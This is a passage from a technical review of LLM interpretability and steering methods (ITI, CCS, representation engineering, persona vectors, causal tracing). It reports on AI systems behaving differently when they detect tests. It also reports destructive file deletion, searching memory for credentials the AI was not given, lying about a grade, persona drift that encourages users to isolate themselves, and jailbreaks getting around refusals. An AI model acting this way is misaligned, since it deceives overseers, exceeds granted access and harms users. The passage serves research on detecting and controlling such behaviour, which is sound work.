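| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |
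| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 1.41 |

The paper's best-known result is that ITI doubled Alpaca's score. On plain LLaMA-7B, however, putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than ITI, and combining the two gained only two more points. ITI hardly changed LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy in this comparison (25.7% to 25.9%), so it affected what the model wrote much more than which answer it ranked first.

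Part of Vicuna's gain came from more cautious answers. Dividing true*informative by the truth score suggests that the informative share of its answers fell from about 93% to 84%. On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that the reply "I have no comment" became more common as they raised the strength. The standard TruthfulQA prompt encourages this reply by telling the model to give it unless completely certain, and by using it as one of the sample answers. ITI may therefore work partly by making the model follow this instruction more strictly. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found the same trade-off in LLaMA2-7B-Chat with a related method that intervenes only on some answers. Using more heads or more strength raised truthfulness and lowered informativeness.

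The printed answers show where ITI helped LLaMA-7B. On superstitions, it changed 8 of 22 answers from false to true and none from true to false. With ITI, the model answered the mirror question by saying that the pieces will break. On weather, it corrected 5 of 17 answers and changed one from true to false, but 10 stayed false. When asked where it rains literally all the time, the model changed its answer from the Pacific Northwest to the tropical rainforest. The grading was lenient in places. For example, it counted as corrected an answer saying that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg.

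All these directions came from TruthfulQA, although the test questions were different. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark for models that have seen none of its questions, and they suspected that giving a model examples from it would overstate the model's truthfulness elsewhere. To see whether the effect carried over, Li and colleagues applied the same directions to three other benchmarks without adjusting anything. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For the first two, the model only had to rank the right answer above a single false one written by GPT-4.

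ITI did not produce the same MMLU gain on the next generation of LLaMA. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA-2-7B's MMLU score barely changed with ITI, from 38.5% to 38.6%. The model's score fell from 41.2% to 40.3% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and rose from 27.3% to 30.5% on OpenBookQA, another science test.

### Contrast-consistent search

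ITI needs answers that people have labelled as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find a truth direction without labels, using contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS pairs a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two resulting statements must be true and the other false, and CCS looks for a direction that satisfies this rule across many questions.

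The two activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" example, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimises the average of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. Assigning 0.5 to every statement would minimize this term, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is the same if true and false swap places, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true".

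Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model remained accurate, at 83.8%.

The main weakness of CCS is that other properties can satisfy the same rule. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference may not be the model's knowledge.

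### Which direction to push along

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the direction on LLaMA-7B, with the best strength they could find for each.

| Direction | Strength | True*informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

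Shifting activations along the probe's own weights gained about 4 points, while shifting them along the difference in means gained nearly 12. The difference in means also changed the model more, as measured by KL divergence, but Li and colleagues found that it tolerated stronger shifts, and they used it in all their other experiments. ITI therefore uses the probe mainly to choose the heads, and the probe has little to do with the direction of the shift.

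This result fits the distinction that Garg and colleagues draw between the direction that reads a feature and the one that writes it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains how the two can come apart when another feature overlaps with truth. Suppose a head has two dimensions and its output is

x = t · (1, 0) + f · (1, 1)

where t is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that varies widely, such as how formal the text is. The first number of x equals t + f, so f blurs it. The second number equals f. Subtracting the second from the first recovers t exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). The difference in means is (2, 0), because f averages out, and it points along the true direction (1, 0).

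Adding (1, 0) to the output raises t by 1 and leaves f unchanged. Adding the probe's weights (1, −1) raises t by 2 but also lowers f by 1, so the text becomes less formal as well as more truthful. The probe's direction differs from the truth direction because it has to cancel f. More generally, if true and false examples have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear separator is Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which helps classification but can tilt the vector far from the direction the model uses.

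In *The Geometry of Truth*, probes built from the difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and their directions influenced the model's output more. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measured how far a probe's direction can be from one found by intervening on the model. Ordinary regression probes were 85 to 90 degrees away, or almost perpendicular, while a ridge regression probe, which penalises large weights, was 26 to 29 degrees away. These probes predicted continuous quantities, so the angles may not apply to the logistic probes in ITI.

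The difference in means still picks up whatever else separates true answers from false ones, which in TruthfulQA may include negations.

### Better probes and newer models

Hoscilowicz and colleagues replaced ITI's linear probes with small neural networks and averaged activations over the last few tokens instead of using only the final one. On LLaMA-2-7B with few-shot prompting, MC1 was 33.5% without intervention, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with both changes. Changing only the probes gave 40.8%, and changing only the number of tokens gave 43.0%, so each change contributed. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain may come from flaws in that format.

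The original ITI recipe can do harm on newer models. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested ITI on several models and compared it with their own way of choosing heads. They train a small autoencoder on each head's outputs and rank the heads by how well the autoencoder's codes separate true answers from false ones. Both methods shift the heads' outputs along the difference in means, but *REAL* shifts higher-ranked heads more strongly.

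| Model | MC1, no steering (%) | MC1, ITI (%) | MC1, heads chosen by REAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

ITI also lowered the share of Qwen's written answers that were truthful, from 76% to 57%. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in newer models in which several heads share the same keys and values. Intervening on heads chosen by the other method raised the share instead, and the two methods' top 48 heads in Qwen hardly overlapped. This suggests that the weak part of ITI on such models is the linear probe, which is mainly used to choose heads.

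A second retest is less informative about ITI itself. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) reimplemented ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 56% with it and 58% without it. The test had only 100 questions, and scores without intervention varied by up to three points between runs. Sun tested only strengths of 5 or less, far below the 15 to 20 that Li and colleagues used.

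In Sun's study, TruthfulQA results depended heavily on the grader. Three AI models graded the same unsteered answers. Llama-3.3-70B rated 61% of them both true and informative, Qwen-235B 51% and GPT-6 Astra 39%. Scores from papers that use different graders are therefore not comparable.

### Is there one truth direction?

ITI relies on the assumption that a direction learned from common misconceptions also works for other kinds of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tests this with probes on four Llama and Gemma models. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

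In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. From the middle layers on, it classified them well. Counting statements were harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probe learned, sometimes making it almost perpendicular to the original. Poulis and colleagues did not steer with these directions, so their results concern only where a probe can detect truth.

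In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics, worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one, so a general truth direction exists.

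That general direction did not help with steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general one lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 increases the ratio itself by only about 5%. The specific directions mostly strengthened answers that were already more probable and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

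## How does representation engineering read and change a concept?

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) worked with the activations of whole layers, whereas inference-time intervention looks for truth in individual attention heads. They applied one procedure to many concepts, including honesty, morality, power, emotion and bias. Representation reading finds a direction that tracks a concept, and representation control uses that direction to change what the model writes.

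### Representations instead of circuits

Zou and colleagues call their approach top-down, in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up as circuits of connected neurons. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through the wiring between individual neurons and another through patterns of activity across populations of them.

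Their practical argument is that finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. They also doubt that circuits could explain a network completely, because many networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weaker, since a network with backup circuits could also survive the loss of a layer. Bartoszcze and colleagues add that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that using a direction across the whole layer avoids this problem. However, a direction shows where a concept is represented but not how the model computes it.

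### Linear artificial tomography

The reading method is called linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with a brain scan. It first puts each example text, or stimulus, into a template.

For a concept such as truthfulness, the template starts with an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, then gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model's next word would have to be a judgement, so LAT records the activation at this last token. When Zou and colleagues used the stimuli without a template, the resulting direction was much worse at picking the more pleasant of two scenarios.

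Representation Engineering treats honesty as a function, meaning something the model does rather than a property of a text. The template tells a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then supplies the same statement as its reply in both cases. LAT records the activation at every token of the reply, on the reasoning that the model has to keep up the behaviour for each new token. Because the replies are identical, any difference between the two runs comes from the instruction.

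The last step turns the activations into one direction. LAT groups them into pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and rescales the difference to length one:

dᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) / |hᵢ − hᵢ′|

LAT then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction is the reading vector v. LAT scores a new text by taking the dot product of the text's activation with v.

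For functions, Zou and colleagues also flip the sign of every second difference, presumably because PCA begins by subtracting the average. Suppose two honest-minus-dishonest differences are (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2). Their average is (0.98, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so PCA would return the second axis and miss honesty. Flipping the second difference to (−0.98, 0.2) makes the average (0, 0.2). Subtracting that leaves (0.98, 0) and (−0.98, 0), so PCA returns the first axis, which the two original differences share.

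The last token is not always the best place to read a concept. Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint to the prompt, with the user suggesting a random answer. On pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios, the accuracy of last-token readings from Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 79.2% to 67.8%. The accuracy of readings at the word "happiness" in the template fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%.

### What "unsupervised" means

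LAT needs little data, usually 5 to 128 stimuli according to the paper's main text, or 5 to 128 pairs according to an appendix. Zou and colleagues describe the procedure as unsupervised because PCA uses no labels. For concepts, they usually pair the stimuli at random, without regard to which one contains more of the concept, and the model can generate the stimuli. They see this as an advantage for future models whose knowledge exceeds that of human labelers.

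Like CCS, PCA can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so researchers still need labelled examples afterwards to choose the sign, as well as the layer. In one test, Zou and colleagues took the direction from 50 school science questions and used 25 more to make both choices. The choice of layer can matter a lot. With another set of stimuli, the layer they chose in Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 54.2% on TruthfulQA, while the best layer in hindsight scored 64.2%. For functions, the instruction acts as a label, because the researcher knows in which run the model was told to lie.

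### Reading truth and detecting lies

The table compares standard MC1 scoring on TruthfulQA with two other ways of picking an answer. In the "asked directly" column, the model rates each answer's truthfulness from "very low" to "very high". The LAT directions come from five examples that the 13-billion-weight model wrote, with five more used to choose the sign and layer.

| Llama-2-Chat | Standard (%) | Asked directly (%) | LAT (%) |
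|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 31.0 | 32.2 | 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often give answers that they internally represent as false. They call this dishonesty, which is a strong word because the models may only be imitating common human errors. Asking the largest model about truthfulness closed about three quarters of the gap between its standard score and its LAT score. Asking the smallest model made almost no difference, so in that case LAT did extract information that the model's answers did not reveal.

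On five other question-answering benchmarks, LAT beat few-shot prompting on average with the same number of examples. But its accuracy varied between runs, as Zou and colleagues discuss in an appendix. An activation has thousands of dimensions and LAT may see only a handful of examples. If they happen to share a superficial feature, PCA sometimes picks up that feature instead of the concept, and a small fraction of runs scored far below the average for this reason. On TruthfulQA, the standard deviation across 15 runs was between 0.3 and 4.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the stimuli.

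For lie detection, Zou and colleagues extracted an honesty vector that distinguished models instructed to be honest from models instructed to be dishonest with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. They then scored every token that Vicuna-33B-Uncensored wrote, summing the scores over the 20 middle layers. In one scenario, the model plays a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and now has to report a grade of D−. The model told the truth at first, but when the user added that it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+ and the detector's signal rose.

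The detector also responded when the model was only discussing lies, for example at a phrase about a grade "too high that it would raise suspicion". A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues present these results as individual cases and report no false alarm rate. The results therefore show that the direction is related to lying, but not that it can reliably detect a lie.

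### Four kinds of evidence

Because a direction can predict a concept without influencing the model, Zou and colleagues ask for four kinds of evidence:

- Correlation: the direction predicts the concept, including on data unlike the stimuli.
- Manipulation: strengthening or weakening the activity along the direction changes the model's behaviour, which shows that it has a causal effect.
- Termination: removing the activity makes the model worse at the task, which shows that the model needs it.
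- Recovery: after the researcher has removed the concept completely, putting this activity back restores performance, which shows that it is sufficient.

They applied the first three to utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it, in Llama-2-13B-Chat. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and steered the model's continuations towards higher and lower utility. They then used a sentiment classifier to check whether the version steered towards high utility was more positive.

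Logistic regression gave the most accurate predictions, but steering along its direction hardly changed the text, much as Li and colleagues found with the probe weights in ITI. A vector from a single pair of words, "Love" minus "Hate", predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model could evidently judge utility without it. PCA did well on all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall. Most of the paper's other experiments cover only correlation and manipulation.

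### Controllers and operations

The simplest way to control a model is to add the reading vector, which pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was a limitation, and they proposed computing a fresh vector for each input. To get this contrast vector, they run the input x through the model with two different instructions and subtract the activations:

v_c = h(x with "Give a truthful answer") − h(x with "Give an untruthful answer")

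They then add v_c while the model processes the original input. Changing one layer alters the input to all later ones, so a contrast vector computed in advance for a later layer would no longer match that layer's input. They therefore change the earliest chosen layer first and compute each later vector only after changing the chosen layers before it. In the 7-billion-weight model, they changed every third layer from layer 8 upwards, with a strength of 0.25.

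The third controller, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains the model to produce the shifted activations by itself. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a low-rank adapter, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. At each chosen layer, the adapted model's activation should match the target

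h_target = h(x) + αv_c + βv

where h(x) is the original model's activation and α and β are fixed strengths. The training loss is the distance between the adapted activation and this target over the tokens of the response. For truthfulness, Zou and colleagues set α = 5 and β = 0, so the reading vector v dropped out. They trained for only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, on general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA. LoRRA is really a form of fine-tuning, but its target is an internal state rather than a text. An operator can merge the adapter into the weights, and the change then persists.

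The table shows three ways a vector can act on an activation, using v = (1, 0) and two activations, one on each side of zero.

| Operation | Formula | (3, 4) becomes | (−3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + v | (4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Conditional amplification | h + sign(h·v)v | (4, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Projection | h − (h·v / \|v\|²)v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Projection is the same as the directional ablation described earlier. Conditional amplification strengthens whatever is already there, so it suits cases where the model's internal representation is correct but its output doesn't reflect it. Zou and colleagues found such a case in Vicuna-13B. A harmfulness vector computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions could still be used to distinguish the two kinds with over 90% accuracy when the prompt contained a jailbreak, a text designed to get around the model's refusals. Yet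 the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions when they came with an automatically generated jailbreak. Adding the vector raised this to 81%, and conditional amplification raised it to 83%. Without jailbreaks, the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 86% with addition and to 88% with amplification. Conditional amplification was therefore slightly better than addition on both measures.

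### Steering towards truthful answers

Zou and colleagues compared the controllers on TruthfulQA, using Llama-2-Chat and the MC1 score. Their variant of activation addition takes the difference between the last-token activations of the two instructions.

| Method | 7 billion weights (%) | 13 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
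| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The contrast vector did best, though it needs more than three times as much computing per answer. Instructing the models to be truthful had not raised their scores, so amplifying the internal effect of an instruction can achieve more than the instruction alone. The multiple-choice format may also favour the contrast vector, because the vector can differ between candidate answers and so may reflect how true each one is, while a reading vector pushes them all the same way.

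In another demonstration, Zou and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B-Chat to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They had the model write sentences about the tower being in Paris, replaced "Paris" with "Rome" in each, computed a reading vector from the two versions, and added it. The steered model also inferred that the tower and the Louvre were in different places, so the change carried over to a new question without changing where the model placed the Louvre. The demonstration covers one fact, and the paper prints only a couple of answers. When Zhang and colleagues later edited many facts with vectors, the edits badly disrupted the model's answers about neighbouring facts.

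Some of the vectors had effects well beyond the concept they were meant for. Llama-2-13B-Chat refused all 500 harmful requests both without steering and with a sadness vector added, but complied with every one when a happiness vector was added. By contrast, a vector for memorised text was quite specific. Subtracting it cut the share of famous quotations that Llama-2-13B completed word for word from 89% to between 38% and 48%, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

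### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic automated the writing of contrasting prompts for personality traits. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the operator supplies only the name of a trait and a short description. A strong language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers under both, and the operator averages its residual stream over the tokens of each answer. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, taken from the layer where it steers most strongly. Because the target model writes its own answers, unlike in LAT's honesty template, the vector can also pick up differences in what the answers are about.

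In Lambert's illustration of steering with an "evil" vector, a strength of 0.5 makes a model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 leads it to suggest manipulation, and 2.5 produces extreme content. Some research suggests that the effect eventually shrinks at higher strengths.

Researchers can also use persona vectors to monitor a model and to screen its training data. The dot product of the vector with the activation at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer, before the model has written anything. Screening picks out examples whose activations lie unusually far along the vector compared with those of the model's own answers.

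The third use is to steer toward an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the model learns less of it. If some training data would make a model more sycophantic, the operator adds the sycophancy vector while training on that data. The vector already makes the model more sycophantic, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. When the operator stops adding the vector, the model should be less sycophantic than ordinary training would have left it.

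Operators can also combine persona vectors. Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost perfectly in line with steering strength. Combining vectors gave less even results. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

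Lu and colleagues, whose work Lambert also describes, extracted vectors for over 275 characters, such as teacher, engineer and trickster. The main difference among them was how closely each resembled the model's usual assistant persona. In long, emotional conversations, models tended to drift away from that persona, sometimes to the point of encouraging a distressed user to withdraw from other people. The researchers countered this with activation capping, which steers only when the drift goes too far:

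h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v

Here v is a unit vector pointing towards the assistant persona, and τ is the lowest level allowed along v. If τ is 5 and an activation measures 2 along v, capping adds 3v. If the activation already measures 6, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which reduced harmful answers with little loss of ability.

### Steering in system cards

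Anthropic now uses steering in some of its safety tests on new models to find out what a representation does, which is a manipulation experiment in Zou and colleagues' sense. One concern is evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its September 2025 report on that model's safety tests, describes an attempt to suppress this awareness inside the model. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers steered with features from a sparse autoencoder and with contrast pairs that presented a scenario as either fictional or real. The steered model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and in some cases its misaligned responses increased. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports an increase from 0% to 8%.

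Anthropic gives more detail in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers subtracted three vectors from an early version of the model: one for awareness of being tested, one for sensitivity to being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1 would match the typical length of a middle-layer activation. Stronger steering produced too many odd outputs. As a control, they steered with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

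Subtracting the three vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making it more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The irrelevant vectors had smaller effects or none, so the act of steering doesn't by itself explain the result. But it is unclear whether the three vectors isolate evaluation awareness. A direction for being tested may overlap with one for suspicion of the user, and suppressing that suspicion would also make a model more helpful to people with bad intentions. A similar vector that Anthropic used only for detection was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method of finding evaluation awareness.

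Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and had the model continue while they steered it. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia, and for personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Consistent with these results, activity along the positive emotion vectors in unsteered sessions was higher than usual just before destructive actions. Steering with a happiness vector similarly made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests.

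Another of these experiments shows that a direction's label does not reliably predict the effect of steering with it. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also stopped the search, because the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect at high strengths. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad behaviour more common before stronger steering suppressed it.

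In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would also use steering on its customers' requests. The system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), listed steering vectors among several methods that would, without telling the user, make the model less effective at developing competing frontier models. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. It now visibly switches such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

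## How does causal tracing look for a fact inside a model?

The steering methods look for a direction that represents a concept across many inputs. Causal tracing instead looks for the layer and token position where a model recalls a single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They give the model a prompt with the subject and relation, and study which activations lead it to predict the object.

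To find where a model uses a fact, Meng and colleagues changed its activations and measured what happened to the answer. A linear probe wouldn't be enough, because it shows only that information is present in a layer, not that the model uses it there. They adapted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

### Three runs of one prompt

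Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The model loses most of its information about which subject the prompt names, and the probability of the right answer falls.
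3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run, but at one layer and token position they put back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

If the probability recovers in the third run, the restored activation contains information that helps produce the answer. Meng and colleagues repeated this run for every layer and token position. "The Space Needle is in downtown" has 7 tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a full map takes 336 restorations. They averaged the results over ten noise samples per prompt.

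Two differences in the probability P of the right answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get a fractional effect. In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" was .923 in the clean run and .001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was .922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to .40, the indirect effect would be .399 and the fractional effect would be .399/.922 ≈ .43, meaning that this activation recovers 43% of the lost probability. The fractions for different activations don't have to add up to one, because restoring different activations can recover much of the same information. For example, the residual stream at layer 15 still contains most of what it contained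 at layer 14.

The fraction is unreliable when the noise barely changes the answer's probability. If the clean probability is .30, the corrupted probability .29 and the restored probability .32, the fractional effect would be 3. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how an analyst's presentation influences a model's numerical estimate, limits extreme values for this reason.

### An early site and a late site

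Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They call this drop the total effect and report an average of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring single activations had strong effects in two places. One, the late site, is at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the activations there. The other, the early site, is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Its effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one activation recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect.

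To find out which part of the layer mattered, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Maps for GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar, though attention in the first layers had a larger effect at the subject's last token than it did in GPT-2 XL.

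### Freezing the MLPs

In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is in downtown" come after "le", the last token of the name, so they cannot affect the model's state at that token. The early site could therefore contain general knowledge about the tower, or just the tower's identity, which later layers would use to look up the city.

Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLPs by restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token while forcing the MLPs at that position to keep their outputs from the corrupted run. Activations restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that the low-layer activations identify the subject and that the middle MLPs add facts about it. In higher layers, the stream already contains those facts,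 so the model no longer needs the MLPs at that position.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localised storage hypothesis, in which the middle MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, and tested this by rewriting a single MLP with ROME.

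### Sufficient or necessary?

If restoring an activation brings the answer back, that activation is sufficient given everything else in the corrupted run, but the model may not need it. To test whether it is necessary, researchers insert the corrupted activation into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an imaginary model with two components, A and B, to explain how the two tests can disagree.

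| How the model gets the answer | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| It needs both A and B | The answer stays wrong | The model loses the answer |

Another of their imaginary models completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer, but restoring the head's output does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who only restored activations would therefore miss the head. A restored activation also includes the results of all the clean processing before it, so the strong effect at layer 15 may be due in large part to earlier layers.

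Tests of necessity can also mislead, because other components sometimes take over when researchers disable one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

The freezing experiment is partly a test of necessity, since it shows that the recovery depends on the MLPs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both the restoring and freezing experiments on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Restoring attention outputs in the early layers had a strong effect in the Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, unlike in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared when they froze the layers where it was most concentrated.

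| Model | Attention frozen (%) | MLPs frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

Restoring therefore pointed to attention in the Qwen models, while freezing pointed to the MLPs. Choe and colleagues think information gets around a frozen attention layer by other routes. They then zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions fitted the subject. In Qwen, zeroing early attention outputs substantially reduced that number.

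They conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs. The results better support the view that both matter, since freezing the MLPs removed most of the effect in every model in the table. Early attention may also be combining the tokens of a name rather than retrieving facts about the thing it names.

### Noise or a different subject

The map depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation changed the answer too little for tracing to work. The maps were similar across different distributions of strong noise, and they stayed similar when the team also corrupted the token after the subject.

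Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token. The peak effect of restoring them was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps, and the peak around layer 16, which was clear with noise, was barely visible with swaps.

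Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing by producing inputs unlike anything in its training data. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", and on clean prompts they give it 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", these heads worked as usual but selected "John". When they added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide this selection fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

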